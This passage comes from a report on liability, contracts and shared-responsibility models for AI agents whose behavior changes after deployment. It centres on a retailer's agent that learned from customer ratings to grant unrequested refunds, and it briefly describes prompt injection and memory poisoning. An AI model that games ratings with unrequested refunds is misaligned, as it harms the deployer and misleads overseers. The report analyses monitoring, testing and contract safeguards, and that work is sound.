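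Neither count separates automatic changes from manual ones, so it is unclear whether any authorized device keeps learning while in use. The FDA's cautious wording suggests that such devices are rare, if they exist at all. Fibresolve changes only when a new version is released.

Dabek's team also looked at how manufacturers plan to tell users about changes. About a quarter of the plans reported no method. Among those that did, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% on notices in the software and 30% on contacting customers directly. Many used more than one method. If a manufacturer updates only the instructions, someone at the hospital has to notice the update.

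### What hospitals check for themselves

The manufacturer has to test each change, keep records and follow any plan it made for monitoring the device in real use. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, discussed in *From Bench to Bedside*, also covers plans for detecting *data drift*, a growing difference between the data the software receives and the data used to develop it. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But the guidance on change plans is for manufacturers, and it is largely up to each hospital to check whether an updated device still works on its own patients.

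Fibresolve's 300 test patients came from two American centers, and 86% were white. A hospital with different patients or scanners might get different results from the same version.

ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published the best evidence on local testing in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). The report uses an American Hospital Association survey that 2,253 nonfederal acute care hospitals answered between April and September 2024, a response rate of 51%. Of the 1,587 that used predictive models, 82% had tested at least a few of them for accuracy on their own data, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after installing them.

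Those figures are lower if we count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. On that measure, 71% had tested for accuracy, up from 63% in 2023, and 57% had tested for bias, up from 44%. The table shows how the results varied in 2024, and its figures appear to use this stricter measure.

| Type of hospital | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Checked after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
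| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| More than 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Uses the leading supplier of health records software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a hospital system makes far more difference to accuracy testing than size does, perhaps because one team can test a model for many hospitals. The gap widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

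The survey probably overstates how well hospitals monitor their models. Hospitals reported their own practices and didn't have to say how often they test or whether they test again after an update. A hospital that tested a model once, years ago, could truthfully report that it had done so. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Many of the models handle jobs such as scheduling and billing, so the survey covers much more than FDA-authorized devices.

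Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of the 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 used generative AI and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The chatbots can change in the same ways as the retailer's agent, and no FDA-authorized plan covers those changes.

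### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it would regulate such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Many of these devices would run on another company's model. According to Covington, the FDA expects the device's manufacturer to evaluate the finished product, and asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to the model vendor's updates, with possibilities such as contracts and technical controls. Model vendors could also voluntarily file information about their models with the agency for manufacturers to use in their device applications. If the retailer's agent were a medical device, this approach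 would make the software firm responsible to the regulator for the effects of a new model version, even one it hadn't asked for.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists the monitoring options: repeating the original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy, favors this trade because it would save manufacturers time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. Those benefits depend on whether the monitoring happens and someone acts on it, and patients would bear more of the risk in the meantime.

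### A change plan for the retailer's agent

Fibresolve answers one question, and doctors can establish whether the answer was right, whereas the retailer's agent handles anything a customer types, often with no single correct reply. A plan that let the agent "learn from conversations" would be far too broad by the FDA's standards.

The software firm could still write a useful plan for the agent's riskiest actions. Refunds are fairly easy to judge because the retailer has a refund policy. The plan could let the agent save notes about products and deliveries but not use them live until a copy of the agent with those notes had passed a fixed set of test conversations. To pass, the copy might have to grant unrequested refunds in fewer than 1% of the conversations and send every report of an overheating appliance to a human.

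These tests would be much cheaper than Imvaria's, since nobody needs a tissue sample, and the firm could run thousands of them. It would need that many for rare but serious mistakes. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, a common rule puts the upper limit of its true failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about:

3 / *n*

So 300 perfect answers about overheating appliances would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%, and it would take 3,000 to bring that down to 0.1%. These figures hold only if the test messages resemble what customers write.

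Testing notes before they go live would suit this agent better than a periodic review, which could come too late for an abrupt change like the one in the refund simulation. If a new batch of notes failed the test, the agent could keep using the last memory that passed, much as Fibresolve can fall back on version 1.

The impact assessment might have been the most valuable part. The software firm would have had to write down what could go wrong when an agent learns from customer ratings, and free refunds are an obvious answer. But if the firm hadn't thought of a less obvious habit, such as the agent judging who could pay in installments, its tests probably wouldn't have covered it either.

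The retailer also has no regulator like the FDA to review the plan. The software firm would write the plan, set the pass marks and grade its own tests unless the retailer insisted on reviewing them. Fewer than half of independent hospitals test most of their models for accuracy, and a retailer without AI specialists seems unlikely to be more thorough.

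## Contracts between vendors and deployers

No regulator will make the software firm show the retailer its test results, so the retailer would have to ask for them in its contract. The contract is also the retailer's best chance of recovering the €400,000, because product liability law in Europe and America largely leaves a business's purely financial losses to contract law. Large companies negotiate these contracts, but smaller ones usually accept the vendor's standard terms, which rarely cover changes in an agent's behavior.

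### Standard terms

According to *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Faegre Drinker, vendors still sell most agents under ordinary software subscription agreements, which typically promise only that the software will be available. The retailer might get a credit on its bill if its agent were offline for a day, but the vendor wouldn't break that promise if the agent stayed online and granted refunds nobody asked for. Vendors also tend to disclaim liability for the accuracy of outputs. They reserve a right to audit customers for unlicensed use but give customers no right to audit the vendor's systems.

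The software firm buys its model on similar terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish standard terms for businesses, and none of the versions in force in 2025 guaranteed accurate outputs. The vendors' warranties covered the service itself, such as Microsoft's promise to meet its service level agreement. Each vendor capped its liability, with some exceptions, at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Each also agreed to indemnify customers, mainly against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property.

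All four vendors kept the right to change their services, but they let customers call a fixed version of a model for a limited time. The table shows how they differed in 2025.

| Vendor | Fixed versions | Retirement of a version | Main exclusions from the indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated model names | Date announced on a public list; notice varied by model | Combination with other products; the customer's own modifications, inputs and applications |
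| Anthropic | Dated model names | At least 60 days' notice | Combination with other technology; the customer's own modifications and inputs |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Numbered versions | Date published in advance, typically about a year after release | Infringement the customer knew or should have known about; bypassing Google's filters |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Named versions, with the option to turn off automatic upgrades | At least a year of availability and 60 days' notice | Deliberate infringement; failure to use required safeguards |

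These are standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate better ones. Vendors often revise the standard terms, so a firm should save a dated copy of the version it accepts.

An indemnity for intellectual property claims would not cover the burn or the refunds. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 also required business customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their own applications. If the burned customer sued a model vendor whose contract had such a term, the software firm might have to pay the vendor's legal fees and any damages awarded.

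Standard terms usually also make the customer responsible for checking outputs, even though businesses buy agents so that nobody has to check each step. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation for four coding agents with eighteen policy documents from seven vendors. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, yet its documentation describes a product that performs the evaluation and records the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber found no record in the documents they collected that would show whether the user had done this evaluation. This finding calls for some caution, because other readers retested the study's eight claims that something was missing and refuted five.

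Under a similar term, the software firm could blame the retailer for every refund that no employee had reviewed. The retailer would be in a better position if its staff read a sample of conversations each week and kept a dated list of them.

### When the old version retires

Version pinning protects a deployer only until the vendor retires the version. Google released version 002 of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model in September 2024 and retired it a year later. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would retire both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. After the retirement date, requests to the old version fail or go to a newer model, depending on the vendor and the customer's settings.

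Suppose the software firm has pinned version A, and the model vendor gives it 60 days' notice of retirement. The firm spends 40 days adapting its instructions and testing version B, then switches. It now has 20 days left to switch back. The retailer's agent took twelve weeks to run up its losses, so a similar fault in version B might not be noticed until two months after version A was retired. The firm could restore an old copy of the agent's memory, but version B would be using it, and the test with Claude Haiku 5.5 showed that a new model can damage a memory it takes over.

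A firm that starts testing version B when it comes out, before any retirement notice, may have many months to return to version A. The retailer can't make that decision itself. It has no contract with the model vendor, so the vendor sends the notice to the software firm, and the retailer may not hear about it unless its contract with the software firm requires the firm to pass it on.

A vendor can keep a model after retiring it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This promise gives customers no right to use a retired model, but a large customer could ask for a narrower right, such as having the vendor rerun the old version on test conversations after an accident. The deployer could also choose a model with public weights and keep its own copy, but it would have to pay for the hardware and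 would probably get a less capable model.

### What each side can't see

Vendors argue that they can't price the risks of a deployment because they can't see how each deployer uses their models. A model vendor charges the same rates to a shop that uses its model to write product descriptions and to one that lets an agent issue refunds. If the vendor had to cover both shops' losses, it would need to charge everyone more. Careful deployers would then help pay for the losses of careless ones, who would have less reason to improve.

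Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) makes a related argument about integrators, firms hired to build agents inside a client's systems. An agent's behavior may depend on poor data, unwritten business rules, or another company's model update, none of which the integrator controls. The integrator's fees may also be small compared with the harm a fast-working agent can do. The law firm concludes, "Neither party can model the risk well."

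Deployers argue that they can't inspect what they are buying. Faegre Drinker compares an agent to an outside contractor. A company that outsources its customer service normally gets promises about the quality of the work and a remedy if the contractor's staff do it badly. Vendors of agents that do the same work often refuse to guarantee the results. The vendor also has much better evidence about the risk, since it can compare agents across hundreds of customers, while each customer sees only its own.

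The vendors' argument is convincing for the model vendor but weak for the software firm, which chose to let ratings influence the agent and hosts the notes. The retailer could supply much of the missing information on one page: what it sells, how large a refund the agent can grant, and which decisions a human reviews. The software firm could then accept liability for use within those limits and refuse it for any other use. This would fit Mayer Brown's principle that a firm should generally bear more of the risk of decisions it has the right and practical ability to make. Mayer Brown admits that the principle is hard to apply when no one has complete control.

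Faegre Drinker also suggests a different kind of contract, in which the vendor uses an agent to provide a service. The software firm would handle the retailer's customer service for a fee and answer for the quality of the work, as a call center would. The retailer wouldn't need to prove whether the model or the memory had caused a bad refund. It would probably pay more, and the software firm would probably insist on controlling the refund policy.

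### Clauses for agents that change

Law firms now recommend several clauses for agents whose behavior may change. Their advice is mostly for negotiated contracts, and it is unclear how often vendors accept these clauses.

**Repeated acceptance tests.** Because an agent's answers vary, Mayer Brown considers one successful test insufficient and suggests setting minimum scores on an agreed set of cases. A contract that requires a new test only "after each update" would cover new model versions but might never have led to a test of the retailer's agent. The contract should therefore also require a test after a fixed number of conversations.

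Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, published in October 2025, describes a "shadow mode" in which an agent works in parallel with the live system without affecting real decisions. The software firm could send each customer's message to both the old and new versions, compare their answers, and show the customer only the old version's. This is a good way to test a new model, but it reveals little about how the agent will change as it learns from ratings, because customers can't rate answers they never see. The habit that cost the retailer €400,000 would not form during such a trial.

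**The customer's right to stop the agent.** Morgan Lewis describes a "kill switch" right to suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. Mayer Brown recommends that the contract identify who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority, add human review or roll back a release. Reducing the agent's authority will often be enough. The retailer could stop the agent from making refunds but still let it answer questions about deliveries. The retailer should also settle in the contract whether it pays the subscription fee while the agent is off, since a firm that has to pay for both an idle agent and temporary staff may wait too long to suspend the agent.

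**Deadlines for retraining.** Some contracts give the vendor a fixed period in which to update or retrain a model that has developed a serious fault. This makes sense if the vendor trains the model itself. The software firm in this case can't retrain another company's model, and retraining would leave the bad notes in place anyway. A deadline for restoring the memory would be more useful. It should be short, because 30 days at the average rate of loss would cost the retailer about €140,000.

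Mayer Brown proposes that the customer have access to the agent's logs, tool use, instructions, model version numbers, test results and signs of drift, and that this right continue for some time after the contract ends. The firm's list of items to hand over on exit includes the agent's settings, instructions, custom code and test sets. Neither list mentions the agent's memory. This is a serious gap for an agent like the retailer's, because the logs could show that the agent made a refund without showing which notes it had read first.

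The contract should therefore specify who owns the memory and in what form the retailer can export it. The Data Act already gives EU retailers some help. Its rules on switching between cloud services, which have applied since September 2025, generally let customers export data generated by their use of a service, but not the vendor's trade secrets. A software firm might argue that the notes are trade secrets because they reveal how its agent works. The retailer should also be careful when reusing the notes, because loading them into another vendor's agent could transfer the refund habit along with the useful product knowledge.

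Many customers ask the vendor not to train models on their data, and Mayer Brown advises them to state this expressly in the contract. The clause protects the customer's information, but the vendor can still change the customer's agent by training on other customers' data. To prevent that, the customer would need notice of any retraining and a fixed version to stay on.

Vendors will want an exception for failures that the customer caused, for instance by not providing data. Mayer Brown would accept one if the vendor reports the problem promptly, continues the work that the problem doesn't affect, and analyzes the cause to confirm that the customer's lapse led to the failure. Under such a clause, the software firm couldn't wait until the €400,000 dispute to complain that the retailer had never sent it any refund figures.

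### A clause for the retailer

The retailer and the software firm could combine these ideas in a clause like this one:

1. The software firm will run the agent on a named model version. It will give the retailer 60 days' notice of a new version. If the model vendor gives it less time, it will tell the retailer within two working days.
2. The agent's notes, self-written tools and workflows are part of the agent. The software firm will copy them every day, record which model version was running, and keep each copy for twelve months.
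3. Before launch, both firms will agree on 1,000 test conversations. The software firm will run them before any change to the model or instructions. It will also run them on a copy of the live agent every week or every 5,000 conversations, whichever comes first.
4. The agent fails if it grants unrequested refunds in more than 2% of the test conversations, or if it doesn't send every report of an overheating appliance to a human.
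5. The retailer will check refunds against its sales records every week and report anything unusual within one working day.
6. The retailer may stop the agent, or take away any of its powers, at any time and without giving a reason. It pays no fee while the agent is off because of a failed test.
7. After a failed test, or when the retailer reports a serious fault, the software firm will restore the last copy that passed within 24 hours. It will use the same model version as before if that is still available. The agent will not save new notes until both firms agree on the cause.
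8. If only one firm broke this clause, that firm bears the loss its breach caused. Otherwise, the firms share the loss equally. Unrequested refunds count as a direct loss.
9. When the contract ends, the retailer will receive the notes and logs in a form that it can read.

The last sentence of item 8 is there because software contracts often exclude "indirect" losses, and the software firm might argue that refunds granted under the retailer's own policy are indirect.

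The 2% limit on unrequested refunds leaves room for ordinary variation. If the agent's true rate is 1%, it will grant about 10 in 1,000 test conversations and will fail the test, by granting more than 20, less than once in 500 tests. If the true rate rises to 3%, it will fail more than 95% of the time. These figures assume that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones, so the firms should replace some of them regularly. A language model may eventually fail any test that allows no mistakes. For overheating appliances, the software firm would therefore be wise to add a fixed rule outside the model that sends any message about smoke or burning to a person.

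If the firms had followed this clause, the refund habit would probably have lasted a week or two. In the original story, the software firm never tested the agent again and the retailer didn't check its refunds for twelve weeks, so both would have broken the clause and each would bear €200,000. An equal split is crude, but it would spare the firms an expensive argument over whose lapse mattered more. The software firm would probably ask for a cap on its share, and a low cap could undo much of the clause's effect. The clause would not limit the burned customer's rights against the software firm under EU product liability law.

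### Model clauses for public buyers

Public authorities in the EU can base their contracts for buying AI on voluntary model clauses. A group of procurement specialists published updated clauses in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight, and a lighter version covers other systems. Private companies could also borrow from either version.

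Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which has to cover payment, acceptance and liability. If that contract capped liability at a low amount, a city that used the clauses for a benefits chatbot could have good rights to information about the system and still be unable to recover its losses. The city would also need to add its own figures, such as how often to repeat the tests and what error rate counts as a failure.

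### Insurance

An insurer can take on some of the loss that neither the vendor nor the deployer wants to bear. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than its vendor promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers legal claims over an AI tool's mistakes when the tool's performance has declined. Armilla's example is a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, so a chatbot that had always been 85% accurate would not qualify.

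This kind of policy depends on a measured starting point, so a deployer that never tested its agent at acceptance would have trouble making a claim. Most of the retailer's customers ask about deliveries and opening hours, so its agent might answer 95% of questions correctly throughout the twelve weeks, and a policy based on overall accuracy would then pay nothing. The retailer would need a policy that measured unrequested refunds and covered its own losses as well as claims by other people.

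Ordinary business insurance is becoming less dependable for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If the retailer's American subsidiary had a policy with that exclusion, and an American customer was burned after following the agent's advice, the insurer could refuse to pay. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, so a deployer needs to check its policy for them at each renewal.

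Insurance affects how much a vendor's promises are worth. A software firm with ten employees may agree to unlimited liability and then go bankrupt after the first serious claim. The deployer should ask for proof that the vendor's insurance covers AI, including behavior the agent learns after release.

### A bank that leaves losses with its customers

A firm outside the contract can also decide who bears a loss. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon announced that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the bank turns away agents it detects using customers' login details, but supports data sharing that customers authorize through approved services.

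Some AI agents will get past banks' controls, and several banks have made their customers responsible for the resulting losses. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that JPMorgan and Bank of America announced such policies in October, followed by Citi, PNC and Citizens in November. The banks won't reverse a transaction that an automated assistant started, even if it was a mistake. Citi's terms also make customers responsible if hackers steal their login details from the agent.

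Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website, anyone who uses an agent on the bank's systems or allows one to operate there is responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". This wording covers behavior that an agent picked up from its own notes. The bank also has an advantage in any dispute about what happened, because its *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), which covers consumer and business accounts, makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error.

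Suppose the retailer banks with JPMorgan and gives its agent the account login so it can send refunds directly. The agent sends €50,000 to people who hadn't requested refunds. The bank refuses to reverse the payments, and the software firm's standard terms exclude liability for what the agent does. The retailer bears the loss because it accepted both companies' terms, which were written to exclude this risk. Neither company has to show that the retailer was careless.

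American consumers have more protection because federal law limits their liability for unauthorized electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But if a customer gives someone their login, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Legislators wrote this rule with relatives and employees in mind, and it isn't clear how it applies to software that does something its user never wanted. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies. The federal consumer protections don't cover business accounts, so the retailer would have to rely on other law or its contracts.

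The banks have a reasonable case, since they can't test an outside agent, read its memory, or choose what it is allowed to do. According to Inteligencia, Citi applies the same reasoning to its own agents, so customers who use them don't take on the extra liability. The exemption also gives customers a strong reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's is better.

A deployer can avoid much of this risk by never giving an agent a full login. Hong describes how Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their investment accounts. The assistants can prepare trades but can't make payments or withdraw money, and the customer has to approve each trade. If the retailer had set similar limits, its agent could still have learned to favor refunds, but an employee would have had to approve the first refund.

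## Cloud shared-responsibility models

The banks leave the risk of outside agents with their customers partly because they can't see inside those agents. Cloud companies have a similar problem with the software customers run on their machines, so they publish a *shared-responsibility model*, a list that assigns each security task to the cloud company or the customer. Several companies and industry bodies have written versions for AI. These cover in some detail who protects an agent's memory from attackers, but they barely cover who should notice when the agent has learned undesirable behavior.

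### The original cloud rule

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its own data, applications and settings.

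The division of responsibility depends on what the customer rents. If the retailer runs its web shop on a rented server, AWS maintains the physical machine, but the retailer has to update the operating system, set the firewall and maintain the shop's software. If the retailer keeps its product photos in Amazon S3, a managed storage service, AWS maintains the operating system too. The retailer still decides who can open the files, so it is responsible if it leaves a folder of customer invoices open to the public. Microsoft's model also covers finished software, such as online email, where the vendor runs the application as well and the customer mainly manages its users and data.

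The shared-responsibility model works well for cloud storage because each side gets the tasks it can perform. AWS can replace a broken disk, and only a retailer that stores its invoices there knows which of its employees should see them. But a stored invoice stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas an agent writes its own notes and then acts on them. This makes it less clear whether the vendor or the deployer is responsible for the notes.

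### Versions for AI

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer turns it into a service with its own stored context and plugins, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Whoever performs a security task is generally responsible for it. This rule is sensible but helps little when two firms disagree about whose task something was. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished software because it leaves them the least to do. It addresses agents further in a companion model.

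AWS had no separate responsibility model for AI as of May 2026, but AWS applies its original rule to Bedrock AgentCore, a managed platform for building agents. It also published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* in November 2025, which sorts agents into four scopes:

1. The agent can only read and recommend.
2. It can act after a human approves.
3. A human starts the task, and the agent then acts alone.
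4. The agent starts tasks by itself.

The retailer's agent fits scope 3 because a customer's message triggers it and it grants refunds without approval, although AWS mentions learning across sessions only under scope 4. AWS recommends security measures for each scope in six areas, including memory. It assigns them all to "organizations", without distinguishing the firm that builds an agent from the firm that uses it.

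Google prefers the term "shared fate", meaning that a cloud company should help customers meet their own responsibilities, for instance through secure default settings and ready-made designs. This could make mistakes less common, but the term doesn't transfer any liability to Google.

Two industry bodies have tried to cover the whole supply chain. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) drew contributors and reviewers from Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Google, Meta and other technology companies. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers, from business use down to the model. Under the framework, each component should have exactly one *accountable* party, which answers for the result, while others may be *responsible* for doing the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent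 Owner" to an earlier scheme that divides 247 control objectives among five roles. The Agent Owner bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does. The retailer would most likely be the Agent Owner, and so have final accountability for a memory it may not be able to read.

The next table applies three of these models to the retailer's agent, assuming the software firm built the agent on a cloud platform and sells it as finished software. Where a model doesn't cover a task, the entry follows from that model's general rule.

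| Task | AWS's rule for its agent platform | Microsoft's general AI model | CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AWS secures the service that runs it | Vendors | Model vendor |
| Instructions | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm |
| Memory | AWS for the store, software firm for the contents | Software firm or retailer, depending on the description used | Split between software firm and retailer |
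| Tools | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm, with some work by the retailer |
| Permissions | Software firm | Retailer | Retailer, with technical work by the cloud company |
| Monitoring | Software firm | Software firm for the application, retailer for its use | Retailer, with tools from the vendors |
| Incident response | Software firm for its agent, AWS for the infrastructure | No firm named | Retailer for the overall plan, each firm for its own part |

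The software firm has more to do in the AWS column because the "customer" there is the firm with the AWS account, which is the software firm. The retailer isn't part of that arrangement. In the other two columns the customer is the retailer, so a sentence such as "the customer monitors the agent" can refer to either firm, depending on the column.

### Where the retailer's notes belong

Suppose the software firm keeps the agent's notes in a cloud company's managed memory service. The cloud company runs the service, the software firm's code selects what to save, and the retailer's shoppers supply the conversations and ratings.

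AWS would hold the software firm responsible for the notes. In its security documentation, AWS compares prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. AWS provides a secure database, but the developer has to stop such commands from reaching it. The same page describes *memory poisoning*, in which an agent saves false or harmful information and uses it later.

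The comparison is fair to the software firm, which wrote the code that saves and retrieves the notes, but it would be unfair to the retailer, which wrote none of that code. It also makes the task sound easier than it is, because developers can reliably block SQL injection but have no similar technique for distinguishing a note that records good service from one that leads the agent to buy good ratings.

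Under Microsoft's general model, either firm could be responsible for the notes. Stored context is part of the application, which the vendor runs when it sells finished software. But in an e-book on AI security, Microsoft makes the customer of finished software responsible for securing any data the service uses or generates, and the agent generated the notes while serving the retailer.

CoSAI divides responsibility more finely. The software firm must limit the agent's memory to what the task needs, and it is responsible for retrieved text that the agent adds to its prompt. The retailer is responsible for what users type and sets the rules on which kinds of data the agent may keep. A shopper's rating is therefore the retailer's responsibility at first and becomes the software firm's when the agent retrieves the note. CoSAI assigns responsibility for each step, but not for the combined effect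 of the thousands of ratings and notes that produced the refund habit.

| Model | Detecting a behavioral change | Restoring an earlier memory |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's original rule | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| AWS's matrix for agents | The "organization", by comparing the agent with its normal behavior | Not assigned |
| Microsoft's general AI model | Not assigned | Recovery is a stage of security work, with no firm named |
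| CoSAI's framework | Two vendors share accountability for the agent's behavior, but neither has to test for gradual change | Not assigned |

AWS's matrix comes closest to requiring someone to detect the refunds. For agents in scope 3, AWS recommends setting a baseline of normal behavior and regularly checking that the agent still serves its original objectives. A first-week baseline for refunds would probably have exposed the problem within a month. AWS also suggests that an agent that exceeds its limits should automatically lose some autonomy, so the retailer's agent might have needed an employee's approval for each refund.

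AWS's advice on protecting memory is less useful here. AWS recommends alarms for an agent that tries to read another user's memory or writes unusually often. The retailer's agent wrote one note per conversation in its usual place, so neither alarm would have gone off. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS warns that invented facts can persist in memory and compound across sessions, and that firms often record memory events without setting alerts for them.

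CoSAI asks for extensive evidence about agents as autonomous as the retailer's, including a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment. Its logging list covers tool use, reasoning and human interventions, but not which memories the agent retrieved. It expects model vendors to keep a version history of their models but has no similar requirement for memory. It also recommends that firms review an agent's level of autonomy every quarter, but the retailer's entire loss could occur between two reviews.

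The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* page on AWS's website calls for "rollback and compensation mechanisms" for transactions across several systems, such as canceling a payment when the matching delivery order fails. A firm could follow this guidance fully, reverse every bad refund it found, and still leave in place the notes that caused them.

Google sells a managed memory service that is closer to what the retailer needs. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains that the service saves an unchangeable copy each time an agent creates or modifies a memory, and that developers can return a memory to an earlier version. The announcement *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!* adds that they have 48 hours to recover a deleted memory. The version history is on by default, but developers can turn it off, so Google offers rollback without requiring it.

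Restoring the agent's notes to an earlier date is also harder when the agent has mostly added new ones. A note from week eight has no week-one version, so the software firm would have to find and delete every note added after its chosen date, as well as restore the notes that changed. It could write a program to do this, but should test it on a copy first.

The software firm might have avoided the problem with a setting that gave each shopper a separate memory. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* keeps memories separate for each identity, and AWS warns developers against letting users share a memory area by default. One shopper's unexpected refund then couldn't have influenced the agent's reply to the next. But the firm gave the agent a memory so that it could learn from earlier cases, and this setting would have prevented that.

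### Arguments for and against the tables

Supporters argue that a clear table of responsibilities prevents firms from neglecting a task because each thought it was another's. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes the usual dispute, in which the model vendor blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. Its framework works through an attack that makes a chatbot reveal personal data. The model vendor is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks, the cloud company for limiting the spread, the developer for the missing safeguards, and the deployer for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. Each firm then knows what to fix, even if they still disagree about money.

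This is a good argument for tasks that someone has already identified, such as comparing refunds with sales every week. But CoSAI gives examples, not results from firms that have used the framework. It also departs from its own rule of one accountable party by having the developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability for the behavior of highly autonomous agents. In the retailer's case, the agent's behavior is where naming one accountable party would help most.

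Critics have a strong point about scope, because these models are mainly tables of security tasks. CoSAI expressly leaves out safety and hallucinations. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how attackers can plant memories that gradually change an agent's behavior. The refund habit was similar, but the retailer had no attacker. Its shoppers gave honest ratings and the notes were accurate, so a security team could check every note for tampering and find nothing wrong. AWS defines memory poisoning more broadly, so that harmful information would count even if it were true, but its recommended defenses are still mostly designed to detect intruders. The Cloud Security Alliance includes safety in its model and treats persistent memory as a problem that its earlier scheme didn't fully cover.

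Another objection is that vendors draw up the tables and give customers work they can't do. With Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing agents, Microsoft supplies the monitoring and audit tools, while the customer configures them and "owns the outcomes" (SoftwareOne, 2026). SoftwareOne, a software reseller, finds this reasonable but warns businesses against treating it as settled, since most haven't built the skills for managing agents that they have for ordinary cloud services. A reseller benefits when businesses think they need help, but the low rates of testing at independent American hospitals also suggest that customers may be unable to do the work.

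Vendors can fairly reply that a cloud company doesn't know the retailer's refund policy and shouldn't read its customers' conversations to learn it. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* distinguishes agents that a vendor runs from those that a business runs itself, because whoever runs the agent controls its memory, logs and tools. On that basis, the software firm should look after the retailer's notes, and the retailer should supply the sales figures that show whether the notes are doing harm.

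Some critics think that no division by component can work for agents. SiliconANGLE argued in September 2026 that cloud computing split responsibility by layers of infrastructure, while agents spread authority along a chain of firms, so the industry should divide accountability for decisions and outcomes instead. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, add that effects can build up over weeks without any single interaction looking wrong. They would measure a firm's contribution to a harm by asking how much less likely the harm would have been without that firm's decisions:

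contribution = P(harm as things happened) − P(harm without the firm's decisions)

Suppose investigators rerun the burned customer's message many times, and the agent gives the dangerous reply in 40% of runs. If the software firm had made the agent ignore its notes on safety questions, the rate would have been 5%, so the firm's contribution is 0.35. If the retailer had sent most overheating reports to an employee, the rate would have been 10%, so its contribution is 0.30. In proportion to these contributions, the software firm bears 54% of the responsibility and the retailer 46%. This assumes that no responsibility falls on institutions such as regulators and that both firms could reasonably have foreseen the harm, since a firm that couldn't have gets no share.

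The result depends heavily on what each firm should have done instead. If the retailer's alternative were never installing the agent, its contribution would rise to 0.40. Investigators would also need the old memory, which the responsibility tables don't require anyone to keep.

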